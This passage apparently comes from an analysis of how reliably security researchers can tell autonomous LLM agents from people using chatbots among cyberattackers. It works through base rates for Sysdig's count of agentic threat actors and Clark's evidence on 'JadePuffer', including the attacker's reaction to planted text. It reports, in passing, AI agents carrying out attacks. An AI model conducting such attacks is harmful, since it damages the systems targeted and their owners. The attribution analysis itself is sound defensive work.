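| Scripts and people without AI | 99,400 | 994 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **1,534** | **496** |
| **Agents as a share of the total** | **0.1%** | **6%** | **16%** |

Most of the attackers that the first test flags are false alarms, even though its error rate is only 1 per cent. The second test removes nearly all of these false alarms. An LLM wrote the commands for 98 per cent of the attackers who remain, but only 16 per cent are agents. More tests of the same kind would hardly raise that share, because they would flag agents and people using chatbots at the same rate. The share could never exceed 100 in 600, or about 17 per cent.

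Clark's lines of evidence for JadePuffer have a similar weakness. The comments and the reaction to planted text strengthen each other as evidence of an LLM, but together they barely help to tell an agent from a person using a chatbot. To tell them apart, an analyst needs either evidence that differs between the two, such as timing, or some knowledge of how many attackers use agents and how many use chatbots. With 500 agents and 100 people using chatbots, the same two tests would be right more than 80 per cent of the time when they identified an attacker as an agent.

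The problem is probably more serious for Sysdig's count of more than 100 agentic threat actors than for JadePuffer. Clark had hundreds of JadePuffer payloads to study, including some quick and quite specific repairs. If Sysdig classified many of the other actors from shorter records, some of them may well be people using chatbots. Sysdig has published no error rate that would help outsiders estimate how many.
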